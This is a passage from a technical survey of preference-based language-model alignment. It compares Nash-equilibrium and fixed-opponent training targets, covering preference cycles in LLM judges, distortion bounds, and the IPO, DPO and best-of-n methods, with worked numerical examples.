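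Chance also produces cycles. A judge who chooses at random makes a quarter of all triples cyclic on average. Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with judges preferring A to B and B to C by three to two, a single verdict per pair yields a cycle 22% of the time. Taking the majority of 25 verdicts per pair reduces this to about 4%. The observed number of cycles therefore needs to be compared with the number in data sets simulated from a model without cycles, fitted to the matrix, using the same number of verdicts per pair.

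Pokharel and colleagues show why the benchmark has to match the data. When Bradley–Terry scores are equally spaced, the cycle rate falls towards zero as the list grows, because most pairs are then far apart in score. The rate stayed flat when three small language models ranked homeless households and emergency patients. But the smaller sets were random samples from the larger ones, and random sampling keeps the expected rate constant for any judge, so the flat rate is no evidence against Bradley–Terry. This property of random sampling also means that a few responses per prompt are enough to estimate the cycle rate for the policy that wrote them.

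*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) builds a benchmark that does not assume the logistic function. It lets the win probability be any increasing function of the gap between two items' average win rates, and simulates 1,000 data sets from the fitted function. It then compares violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the condition under which every fixed opponent leads to the same unpenalised target. If items A, B and C are ranked in that order, the violation is how far A's win rate over C falls below the larger of A's win rate over B and B's win rate over C.

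However, this measure can miss a difference between the two targets because it ranks items by average win rate. In the earlier example without a cycle, the targets differ, but ranking by average win rate puts B first and gives a violation of zero. Ranking by head-to-head wins puts A first and gives a violation of 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40.

The last check tests for this disagreement directly by taking each response in turn as the baseline and finding which response beats it most often. If the same response does best against every baseline, the choice of μ cannot affect the unpenalised target. In the earlier cycle, C does best against A, A against B, and B against C. The check needs repeating on simulated data, because chance can change the winner when responses are nearly tied.

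The same test works for whole models. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by win rate, using each in turn as the baseline, and found that only 20% kept the same position in all 20 rankings. But they found no cycle among the models after averaging both presentation orders. Averaging across instructions had mostly removed the cycles on individual instructions, though smaller inconsistencies remained.

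### Measured rates

Xu and colleagues used instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, in their main experiment. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) presents a data set of human preferences between long answers to questions and tests three language-model judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate for GPT-4o's labels on Nectar, another preference data set.

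| Source | Judge | Share of triples or instructions with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* | GPT-4o | 2.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is not far below the 25% that coin flips would produce. GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate came from three models of similar quality, which is the more relevant case for training because training often compares responses from nearly identical policies. The figures are not strictly comparable, since *LFQA-HP-1M* includes triples it classes as untestable in its total, and excluding them would raise its rate. All of these judges are old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger judges have tended to produce fewer cycles, though Gemini-2.5's result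 doesn't fit that pattern.

A judge whose preferences contain more cycles can still be more accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* found that asking a judge to reason step by step before comparing two responses made it more accurate but also more cyclic. Xu and colleagues likewise found more cycles with step-by-step reasoning, even though it reduced order bias.

Chawla and colleagues separate real cycles from noise in a way that none of these rates does. They had seven open-weight models compare all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope lives longer. Violations exceeded the benchmark for every model and task, even with the prompt wording and the order held fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points, so some of these statistically significant results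 are too small to matter.

People disagree about what such inconsistencies mean. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent orderings and draws on a different one each time, much as a population contains different voters. *ELSPR* (2025) treats the inconsistencies as defects and removes cyclic preferences from the data used to train judges. If the cycles reflect real disagreement, removing them discards the structure that the equilibrium is meant to handle. But if they are mistakes, leaving them in makes the equilibrium spread probability over responses for no good reason.

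The factual tasks at least partly support the second reading. City populations are a matter of fact, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its inferred orderings and 41st in the main one. Several orderings also cannot fully explain the violations, which exceeded the benchmark even in cases where Chawla and colleagues could find only one ordering.

There is less evidence on people. Psychologists have studied intransitive choices by individuals since Amos Tversky's 1969 work, but a preference data set with one pair of responses per prompt has no triples to test for cycles. Chawla and colleagues analysed human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, and inferred three orderings that account for 59%, 26% and 15% of the comparisons. These shares show clear disagreement, but they don't measure how often cycles occur. If everyone followed one of these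 orderings without error, the largest group would win every vote and the majority preferences would have no cycles.

### What judge errors do to the equilibrium

Suppose every estimated preference is within ε of the true one. The equilibrium computed from the estimates has an estimated win rate of at least 1/2 against any opponent, so its true win rate is at least 1/2 − ε and its exploitability is at most ε. By a similar argument, the best response computed from the estimates against a fixed policy μ has a true win rate within 2ε of the best possible.

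An error in the judge's estimates can change the equilibrium policy far more than its win rate. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.55, but the judge estimates the probability that A beats C as 0.45. This error creates a balanced cycle, and the equilibrium changes from always giving A to giving each response a third of the time. Against an opponent that always gives A, the mixture wins 46.7% of comparisons, so its exploitability is only 0.033.

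The bound assumes that the error is small for every pair, which good average accuracy on test data doesn't guarantee. Training favours responses that the judge overrates, so errors may be largest on the responses that the trained policy tends to produce.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, use the term "fragile consensus" for a policy that relies on margins too slim to distinguish from noise. Their remedy is to let the opponent choose the preference function as well as a policy:

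max over π, min over π′ and p of P_p(π ≻ π′), with the usual KL penalties for both policies.

Here p is any set of pairwise preferences whose KL divergences from the estimates sum to at most ρ over all pairs. Moving one preference from 0.55 to 0.45 adds about 0.02 to the sum, while moving one from 0.95 to 0.5 adds about 0.83. A small ρ therefore allows a slim majority to be reversed, but not a large one. Ignoring the penalties, the solution guarantees a minimum win rate under every such p. As in the ordinary game, that minimum cannot exceed one half.

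Solving this game exactly is computationally hard, so Ahmed and colleagues replace the strict budget with a penalty weight γ for exceeding it. The replacement game has four players, controlling the policy, its opponent, the preferences and γ. Its value can overstate the guarantee only by a small, adjustable error, but may understate it by up to ρ times the smallest permitted γ. Their convergence proof needs that minimum to be at least 1/(4τ). With ρ = 0.02 and τ = 0.1, the possible understatement is 0.05. With τ = 0.008, which Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, it is 0.625, and the bound is useless unless a further condition makes the two games equivalent.

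In small games, the robust policy had a better worst case than Nash-MD on every prompt. On a summarisation task, outside language-model judges preferred it in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues say these experiments illustrate the method but do not verify its guarantees.

The developer still has to choose ρ, and a budget based only on sampling error will not cover a bias present throughout the data. Cycle tests can also miss such a bias, because, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out, a consistent preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits Bradley–Terry scores perfectly.

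## Choosing between a fixed opponent and the equilibrium

A fixed opponent makes sense when a developer knows which model the new one has to beat. Otherwise the case for the equilibrium is stronger, mainly because its guarantees hold against every opponent. Some of the best-known objections to the equilibrium apply equally to optimising against a fixed opponent.

### Which responses the equilibrium uses

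The unpenalised equilibrium always gives a Condorcet winner if one exists. Liu and colleagues showed this for language-model training, as did *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).

When there is no Condorcet winner, the natural substitute is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside the group. If A, B and C form a cycle and each beats D, the Smith set is A, B and C. Liu and colleagues proved that, barring exact ties, the equilibrium uses only responses from this set. To see why, suppose the equilibrium policy sometimes gave D. An opponent could copy the policy but leave D out, keeping the other responses in the same proportions. It would tie against the responses it copied and beat D, so it would win more than half of the comparisons, which is impossible at equilibrium. Optimising against a fixed opponent can lead to a response outside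 the Smith set. In the earlier example without a cycle, it led to B even though A beat every other response.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked how far these properties depend on the exact payoff. They replaced P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for a general function Ψ. The game selects every Condorcet winner exactly when a losing comparison always pays less than a tie and a winning one never does. For functions that are continuous at one half, staying inside the Smith set also requires gains and losses to balance:

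Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

The log-odds payoff meets both conditions. A preference model that misjudges the size of every majority also meets them, as long as it gets each majority's direction right and its two probabilities for a pair add up to one. Shi and colleagues note that several models in use do not guarantee that the probabilities add up to one. Getting the direction right is hardest when majorities are slim.

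Adding an exact copy of a response to the unpenalised equilibrium does not change the probabilities of the other responses. If A has a probability of 0.4 and someone adds a second copy, the two copies share the 0.4. More generally, if several responses all do equally well against each outside response, how they do against each other does not affect the probabilities outside the group. Voting theorists call this composition consistency. Population consistency requires that a policy that is optimal for each of two groups of judges is also optimal for the groups combined. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proved that only the equilibrium meets both requirements. The fixed-opponent target is also population consistent, because its win rates are averages over judges, so the two targets differ in how they treat similar responses.

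Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy of a response can change the equilibrium, however close the copy is. Suppose 50.1% of judges prefer A to B, so the equilibrium always gives A. We then add A′, a rewording of A that beats A 50.1% of the time and loses to B by the same margin. The three responses form a balanced cycle, and B's probability rises from zero to one third. The change matters little, though, because always giving A now has an exploitability of only 0.001.

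A KL penalty also weakens the argument from clones. Suppose judges are evenly split between A and B and the reference policy is uniform, so each response has a probability of one half. If we add a copy of A and keep the reference uniform, the two copies of A together get two thirds. If the copies instead share the probability that the reference gave to A, nothing changes, and the same is true of a fixed opponent. A language model that words one answer in many ways is closer to the second case. The argument from clones is therefore strongest when comparisons come from a curated pool, where the number of near-duplicates depends arbitrarily on how the pool was collected.

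The equilibrium can also shift in odd ways when options are added or preferences change. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two voters out of three prefer the first option to the second, so the second has a probability of zero. Adding a third option that completes a cycle raises the second option's probability to one third. A response can even lose probability by becoming more popular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, every response gets one third. If some judges then move A above B, so that A beats B 70% of the time, A's probability falls to one quarter and C's rises to one half, because B, the only response that beats C, is now a worse choice.

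### What comparisons reveal about welfare

Comparisons show which response people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 51% of users value A at 0.55 and B at 0.50, while the other 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.28 for A and 0.75 for B. But if everyone always picks their own favourite, A wins 51% of comparisons, so both optimising against a fixed opponent and finding the equilibrium lead to A.

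Noise in people's choices helps here. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang assume that each user assigns each response y a utility u(y) between 0 and 1, and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(y′))). The sharpness κ, which the papers write as β or η, sets how reliably people pick the response they value more. With κ = 5, the near-indifferent majority picks A only 56% of the time, while the minority picks B 99% of the time. A's overall win rate drops to 29%, so B is optimal under both targets.

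The paper measures how much welfare a method can lose by its distortion. This is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 4 guarantees a quarter of the best achievable welfare, as *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) explains in the setting of elections. For the equilibrium, the distortion is

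D(κ) = (κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is close to κ/2 when κ is large. No method can guarantee better if each user supplies a single comparison. Without a KL constraint, RLHF has a distortion of at most D(κ)², and for large κ it is at least about κ. The same bounds cover direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but has the same solution in this analysis.

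| κ | Distortion of the equilibrium | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO, no KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for the equilibrium is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is L = 1/4. The straight line from zero to κ has a smaller slope, ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1, this gives

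σ(κ(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ κ(Lu − ℓv).

Averaging over users and responses turns the left side into a win rate minus one half and the right side into average utilities. The equilibrium policy has a win rate of at least one half against the policy with the highest average utility, so L times the equilibrium policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the highest. The ratio of the highest average utility to the equilibrium policy's is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals D(κ).

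A policy trained against a fixed μ has a guarantee only against μ, not against the best policy. The proof for RLHF has to use μ as an intermediate step and apply the inequality twice, which squares the bound. Unpenalised RLHF and the unpenalised fixed-opponent objective both choose the μ-weighted Borda winner, so these bounds apply to both.

With a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, the equilibrium keeps the same bound, measured against the best policy within the limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in κ. *Distortion of AI Alignment* shows this with a construction. Taking κ = 10, suppose one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and the other responses at 0, while everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Nearly all the compared responses are C, so the scores of A and B depend on how often they beat C. Both rarely do, but B wins slightly more often because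 of the few users who value it. If the reference policy almost never produces C and the KL limit keeps C rare in the trained policy, the choice is between A and B. RLHF then favours B, whose average utility is about 1/500 of A's. Maximising the plain win rate against μ also favours B, because it ranks A and B the same way. The equilibrium favours A, which beats B in 73% of comparisons.

That example requires the compared responses to come from a very different distribution from the reference policy. The paper leaves open how badly RLHF can do when μ = π_ref, a common arrangement, where the only known lower bound is about κ. If the two responses in a pair are drawn in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed κ.

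The bounds assume that every user follows the logistic choice rule with the same κ, and that the policy can take any probabilities within the KL limit. The main statements also assume unlimited comparisons, although the paper gives error terms for finite samples. The distortion ratio depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If even the worst response were worth 0.5, no method could have a distortion above 2. The bounds also describe worst cases, so they give little information about a typical population. As κ grows, choices approach simple votes and the guarantee disappears for every method.

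One way to recover how strongly people feel is to collect better data. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of user types. A developer can then optimise any welfare measure. The time people take to decide may also indicate the strength of their preferences.

A guarantee for the whole population can still leave a group badly served. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the bound to many groups at once. Its method, GLHF, uses what a system knows about its users to give different groups different mixtures of responses. The groups may overlap, so solving a separate game for each one won't work. Instead, GLHF keeps a mixture for every group, combines those of the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after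 that user's single comparison. With enough data, every group named in advance gets a distortion of at most D(κ), relative to the best single policy for that group. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

Like-minded groups have a stronger guarantee. Let the gap be the average utility a group loses when its members share the best single policy instead of each getting their favourite response. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the group's average utility falls below that of the best shared policy by at most (D(κ) − 1) times the gap, plus sampling error. With κ = 5, a gap of 0.05 and a best shared policy worth 0.80, the group gets at least 0.72, ignoring sampling error, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.32. The theorem covers any policy that is nearly unbeatable within the group, so it also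 applies to an ordinary equilibrium if the whole population broadly agrees.

GLHF was also tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one comparison per person simulated from the ratings. The worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under the ordinary equilibrium. Choosing among four coffees is very different from generating open-ended text, and GLHF requires the system to know which groups a user belongs to.

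### The case for a fixed opponent

A developer about to replace a deployed model wants to know whether the new one is better. The fixed-opponent objective, with the deployed model as μ, targets exactly that comparison, and without a penalty no policy can win it more often. The equilibrium promises only not to lose. A KL penalty improves this promise when the deployed model is also the reference policy, because the reference pays no penalty itself:

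P(π* ≻ π_ref) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π*, π_ref).

In the earlier cycle with τ = 0.1, this guarantees a win rate of 51.5%, and the equilibrium's actual win rate was only about one percentage point below the best response's.

The difference can be small on real preferences too. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Against an opponent that picked films uniformly, the Borda rule won 77.8% of comparisons, and the equilibrium won 77.1% while also protecting against every other opponent. The equilibrium was also harder to manipulate. When a group misreported its preferences, the probability of choosing its favourite film rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points under the equilibrium and 6.1 under the Borda rule.

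The fixed-opponent target also accounts for the size of majorities. It can rank a response that beats most alternatives comfortably above one that narrowly beats them all, which Halpern and colleagues describe as favouring broad acceptability. Critics of the Borda count reply that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Many developers discard the margins by reducing the votes on each pair to a single majority label. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these labels ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which puts a Condorcet winner first.

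The other attraction of a fixed opponent is the closed-form solution given earlier, in which each response's score stays the same throughout training. The equilibrium has no such fixed scores.

Stability is a weaker argument than it first seems. If every preference probability changes by at most ε, the penalised best response to μ moves at most ε/(2τ) of its probability to other responses. The same bound holds for the regularised equilibrium. For two equilibria π₁ and π₂, computed from preference matrices P₁ and P₂, the fixed-point equation gives

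τ [KL(π₁, π₂) + KL(π₂, π₁)] = (π₁ − π₂)ᵀ P₁ (π₁ − π₂) + (π₁ − π₂)ᵀ (P₁ − P₂) π₂.

The first term on the right is zero because the two preferences in each pair add up to one. The rest is the expression for a fixed opponent, with π₂ in place of μ. Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, then gives the bound in both cases. With τ = 0.1, errors of one percentage point can move at most 5% of the probability. With τ = 0.008, the bound is 62.5%, so neither target is reliably stable.

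The main weakness of a fixed opponent is that a series of releases can each beat the last and still return users to the original policy. In the cycle used earlier, a developer could replace A with C, which wins 60% of comparisons, then C with B, which wins 70%, and then B with A, which also wins 70%.

### Majorities and minorities

When there are only two responses, the unpenalised equilibrium always chooses the one the majority prefers, however small the majority. Kim and colleagues point out that unpenalised RLHF does the same. So does the best response to any fixed opponent, since the targets never differ in this case. This objection is therefore a reason to change the objective or add a penalty, not a reason to prefer a fixed opponent.

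A penalty makes the result less extreme, but it does not generally make a response's probability match the share of people who prefer it. If 51% prefer A and the reference policy is evenly split, A's probability is 0.525 at τ = 0.1 and 0.78 at τ = 0.008. Matching the 51% would require τ ≈ 0.25, while matching a 90–10 split would require τ ≈ 0.18, so no single τ works for both.

Shi and colleagues ask whether a different payoff could achieve preference matching, which under Bradley–Terry means giving each response a probability proportional to its strength. If A and B are the only responses and people prefer A 51% of the time, a matching policy produces A 51% of the time. They assume that the payoff for a pair of different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, and that this function is the same for every pair and does not involve the number of possible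 responses. They prove that no such payoff makes the target the only equilibrium in every case. A payoff that uses the number of responses can, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

The theorem applies to games without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty at τ = 1, a uniform reference policy and log-odds as the payoff, Bradley–Terry preferences give probabilities exactly proportional to strength. This exception is mostly theoretical, because a uniform distribution over all possible texts is not a useful reference policy.

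Kim and colleagues aim for a different kind of proportionality, in which a response's probability reflects the share of people who rank it first. Drawing a person at random and giving their favourite response would achieve this perfectly. But pairwise data cannot reveal those shares, because populations with different favourites can produce identical preference functions. The data does give an upper limit. If 60% of people prefer C to A, at most 40% can rank A first. The limit for each response is its result in its worst pairwise comparison,

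u(y) = min over y′ ≠ y of P(y ≻ y′),

and the method makes each response's probability proportional to u(y). In the earlier population with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the limits for A, B and C are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. They add up to one, so the method recovers the shares exactly, whereas the equilibrium is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). In general the limits add up to more than one and the match is only approximate.

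No rule can both guarantee every group a fixed fraction of its proportional share and always select a Condorcet winner. In a 51–49 split, for example, always selecting the majority's choice leaves the other 49% with nothing. In the film data, the proportional method gave each film at least 49% of its proportional share, while the equilibrium and the Borda rule gave some films nothing. However, the proportional method's win rate against the uniform opponent was 59.9%, about 17 points below the equilibrium's. That loss may be acceptable when people differ in taste. It makes less sense for questions of fact, where a wrong answer shouldn't be given a tenth of the time just because a tenth of judges prefer it.

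### Randomised answers and playing first

When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium policy has to randomise between answers, so two people who ask the same question may get answers that differ in substance. Pásztor and colleagues object to this where consistency matters. A developer could draw one answer per prompt and reuse it for everyone, but the equilibrium's guarantee applies only before the draw. Once the answer is fixed, an opponent can be chosen to give a response that beats it.

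Their alternative, Stackelberg learning, lets the two sides move in turn. A leader π gives a response y, and a follower ω sees it before replying with y′. Leaving out the KL penalties on both sides, the objective is

max over π, min over ω of the average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from ω(· | y).

The leader gains nothing by randomising, since the follower sees the result. Its solution is the response with the largest u(y), meaning the best worst-case comparison. Voting theorists call this rule the minimax Condorcet method. In the first worked cycle, the worst results are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.3 for C, so the leader always gives A and the follower replies with C.

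The leader is thus the least exploitable policy that always gives the same response. It selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but otherwise it can select a response outside the Smith set. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, and D beats each of them with probability only 0.45. The lowest win rate is 1/3 for A, B and C but 0.45 for D, so the leader always gives D, even though D loses to every other response, while the equilibrium never gives it.

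The follower is also useful after training, when a user keeps asking for another answer until their favourite appears. For the balanced cycle of three equal groups, Pásztor and colleagues calculate that sampling repeatedly from the equilibrium produces the favourite within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70%. With a leader and follower, the figures are 67% and 100%, because each reply moves one step around the cycle.

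This advantage depends on the cycle. If 51% of users prefer A to B and the rest prefer B, the follower's best reply to A is also A, so the minority never sees B. Sampling repeatedly from the equilibrium never shows them B either. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies systems that offer each user several responses, with the goal of eventually satisfying everyone. It proves that drawing more samples from the equilibrium policy does not achieve this goal. It then proposes a different symmetric game and proves that a symmetric equilibrium of that game does.

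### Averages and tails

A policy can win 60% of comparisons by doing moderately well everywhere or by combining large wins with serious failures. The preference game treats the two as equal. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proposes risk-sensitive games, which replace the average over the opponent's responses with a risk measure R that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The equilibrium condition becomes

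π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( R[P(y ≻ y″)] / τ ), with y″ drawn from π*.

If R is the ordinary average, this is the regularised equilibrium again. If R instead averages only the worse half of the outcomes, a response that beats each of the opponent's responses 60% of the time still scores 0.6. A response that wins 90% of the time against half of them and 30% against the other half drops from 0.6 to 0.3.

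Risk measures are not linear, so one player's gain may not equal the other's loss. The paper proves that a unique equilibrium still exists when τ is positive, in which both players use the same policy. Its guarantee of fast convergence requires τ to exceed twice a constant set by the risk measure. With a risk measure, the equilibrium policy may lose to another policy on average.

Without a KL penalty, a Condorcet winner is still an equilibrium of the risk-sensitive game. If the opponent always gives the same response, there is only one outcome to average, so R has no variation to account for. Sensitivity to the opponent's responses therefore does not protect a minority that a Condorcet winner harms. P(y ≻ y′) alone does not reveal this harm either, because it is already an average over judges. The framework also allows a risk measure across groups of judges, which addresses the problem, but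 a developer then needs to know how the groups' preferences differ.

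## Training against a fixed opponent

For a fixed opponent μ, the penalised target is the closed-form policy given earlier, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ) and then normalises. For a language model, the normalising constant is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. Offline training cancels the constant by comparing responses in pairs. Online training and best-of-n sampling don't need it, because they work only from samples.

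### Offline training on stored comparisons

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues turned the closed form into a training loss called identity preference optimisation (IPO). It needs only a stored set of comparisons, and the model generates nothing during training.

The derivation starts by writing the closed form for two responses, y and y′, and dividing one by the other. The constant cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

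log( π(y) / π(y′) ) − log( π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ) = ( P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ) ) / τ.

Write h(y, y′) for the left-hand side. It measures how much more the policy favours y over y′ than the reference does. If μ and π_ref cover the same responses, only the target policy satisfies the equation for every pair, so training can minimise the squared error

average of [ h(y, y′) − ( P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ) ) / τ ]², with y and y′ drawn independently from μ.

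The data does not contain these win rates, only a verdict on each pair. Let I be 1 if the judge preferred y and 0 otherwise. IPO puts the verdict where the difference in win rates stood:

average of [ h(y, y′) − I / τ ]².

The two losses differ only by a constant, even though I averages to P(y ≻ y′) for a given pair, not to a difference between two win rates. When the squares are expanded, the only term that involves both the policy and the verdicts is the product of h and I. Here h = g(y) − g(y′), where g(y) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). For a given y, the verdict averages to P(y ≻ μ) over all y′, and for a given y′, it averages to 1 − P(y′ ≻ μ) over all y. The mean of the product is therefore that of g(y) × (2P(y ≻ μ) − 1). The matching term in the first loss has the same mean, because win rates against μ average one half when the responses come from μ. The argument fails if the two responses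 in a pair come from different models, as they do in some data sets.

The last step uses each comparison in both orders, with I = 1 when the winner comes first and I = 0 when the loser does. Swapping the responses only flips the sign of h, so the two terms average to

½ [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + 1/(4τ²).

Dropping the constant gives the loss for one pair, with winner y_w and loser y_l:

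( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ) )².

Suppose the reference policy gives the winner a log-probability of −60 and the loser −58, while the policy in training gives them −57 and −59. Then h = (−57 + 59) − (−60 + 58) = 4. With τ = 0.1 the loss is zero at h = 5, so here it is (4 − 5)² = 1. It was 25 at the start of training, when the policy equalled the reference and h was zero. The next gradient step raises the winner's log-probability further relative to the loser's. At h = 6 the loss would also be 1, but the step would lower the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's.

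When judges disagree, h falls between −5 and 5. If A and B are the only responses and 70% of judges prefer A, minimising 0.7(h − 5)² + 0.3(h + 5)² gives h = 2. The closed form for two responses gives the same value, (0.7 − 0.5)/0.1.

DPO instead uses −log σ(τh) as its loss for a pair, which keeps falling as h grows. If one response wins every comparison in the data, DPO pushes its probability towards one whatever the value of τ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three responses and one verdict per pair. In the same example, IPO stayed close to the reference policy as long as τ was large. Stored data often has only one verdict per pair too, which makes every preference look unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is less affected because its reward model underfits such data.

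### Online training with a preference model

A developer with a preference model can also optimise the win rate directly. Each step samples a prompt, draws y from the current policy and y′ from μ, and asks the preference model for P(y ≻ y′). It then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y) × [ P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

The update makes y more likely when the bracket is positive and less likely when it is negative. For example, if y beats y′ with probability 0.8, the policy produces y twice as often as the reference, and τ = 0.1, then the bracket is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.069 = 0.231, so y becomes even more likely. Subtracting one half reduces the noise in the update without changing its average, because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero under π.

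The average update is zero when P(y ≻ μ) − τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) is the same for every response y, which gives the closed form again. Munos and colleagues ran this method with the reference policy as the opponent, but μ can be a different policy. Because μ never changes, a developer can generate responses from it once and reuse them throughout training.

IPO and the policy gradient aim at the same policy but use their samples differently. Calandriello and colleagues point out that IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair, whereas the policy gradient adjusts only the probability of the policy's own response. IPO may therefore learn more from each comparison, but the policy gradient always learns from responses from the current policy.

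### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling involves no training. A base policy generates n responses, a judge picks the best, and the user sees only that one. The base policy is both the reference and the opponent.

Suppose the judge ranks all responses without ties and the base policy hardly ever writes the same response twice. Best-of-n samples n responses from the base policy and keeps the one the judge ranks highest. The opponent's response is one more sample from the same policy. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, and the opponent wins only if its response is the best, so best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1). For n = 4 this is 80%.

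The KL divergence follows from the same ranking. Let u be a response's percentile among the base policy's responses, as a number between 0 and 1. Under the base policy u is uniform, and the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n, this comes to

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which for n = 4 is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence, and that n/(n + 1) is only an upper bound on the win rate. In their simplest example, the base policy writes A and B equally often, and A is always better. Best-of-4 then returns A unless all four samples are B, which happens one time in 16. Its divergence is 0.459, well below the 0.636 given by the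 expression. Its win rate is 72%, because the opponent also writes A half the time, which usually results in a tie.

When ties are rare, best-of-n does almost as well as any policy can at the same divergence from the reference. At a divergence of 0.636, the closed-form policy wins 80.4% of comparisons and best-of-4 wins 80%. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n and the KL-constrained solution are asymptotically equivalent.

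All of this assumes that the judge ranks responses correctly. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analysed a judge that sometimes gets the order wrong. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the judge misorders 1% of pairs from the base policy, the true win rate can therefore be up to 4 percentage points below the apparent one for n = 4, and up to 64 points below it for n = 64. Beyond some n, extra samples mostly find responses that the judge overrates. When n is well tuned, best-of-n is optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that only sample the base policy and query the judge.

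Sriraman and Block also propose returning a random response from the top 1/M of the samples, which caps the damage at about M times the judge's error rate, regardless of the number of samples. This is somewhat less efficient than best-of-n. With many samples, picking from the top quarter wins 87.5% of comparisons at a divergence of about 1.39, while best-of-9 wins 90% at about 1.31.

Preference cycles cause a different problem, because a set of sampled responses may have no best one. This happens if the set consists of three responses where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A knockout tournament would still produce a winner, but the winner would depend on the draw. A reward model would also produce a winner, because it gives each response a single score and so can't represent the cycle.

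In a balanced cycle, no selection rule raises the win rate against the base policy. If the base policy writes A, B and C equally often, each response wins exactly half of its comparisons with the base policy, so any selection from them also wins half, for every n.

For n = 2, Zhang and Ranganath give a formula that holds for any preferences:

win rate = 1/2 + 2 × variance of P(y ≻ μ), with y drawn from the base policy μ.

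The formula follows because best-of-2 returns y with probability 2μ(y)P(y ≻ μ), so its win rate is twice the average of P(y ≻ μ)², and P(y ≻ μ) averages one half. Under a strict ranking of many responses, the win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, and the formula gives 2/3, matching n/(n + 1) for n = 2. In the cycle worked through earlier, with μ = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the variance is only 0.004, so best-of-2 wins 50.8% of comparisons, while always giving A would win 60%. A larger sample can close this gap if the judge picks the response with the highest average preference over the rest of the sample, because that average approaches P(y ≻ μ) as n grows.

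### Ordinary RLHF as a best response to its data

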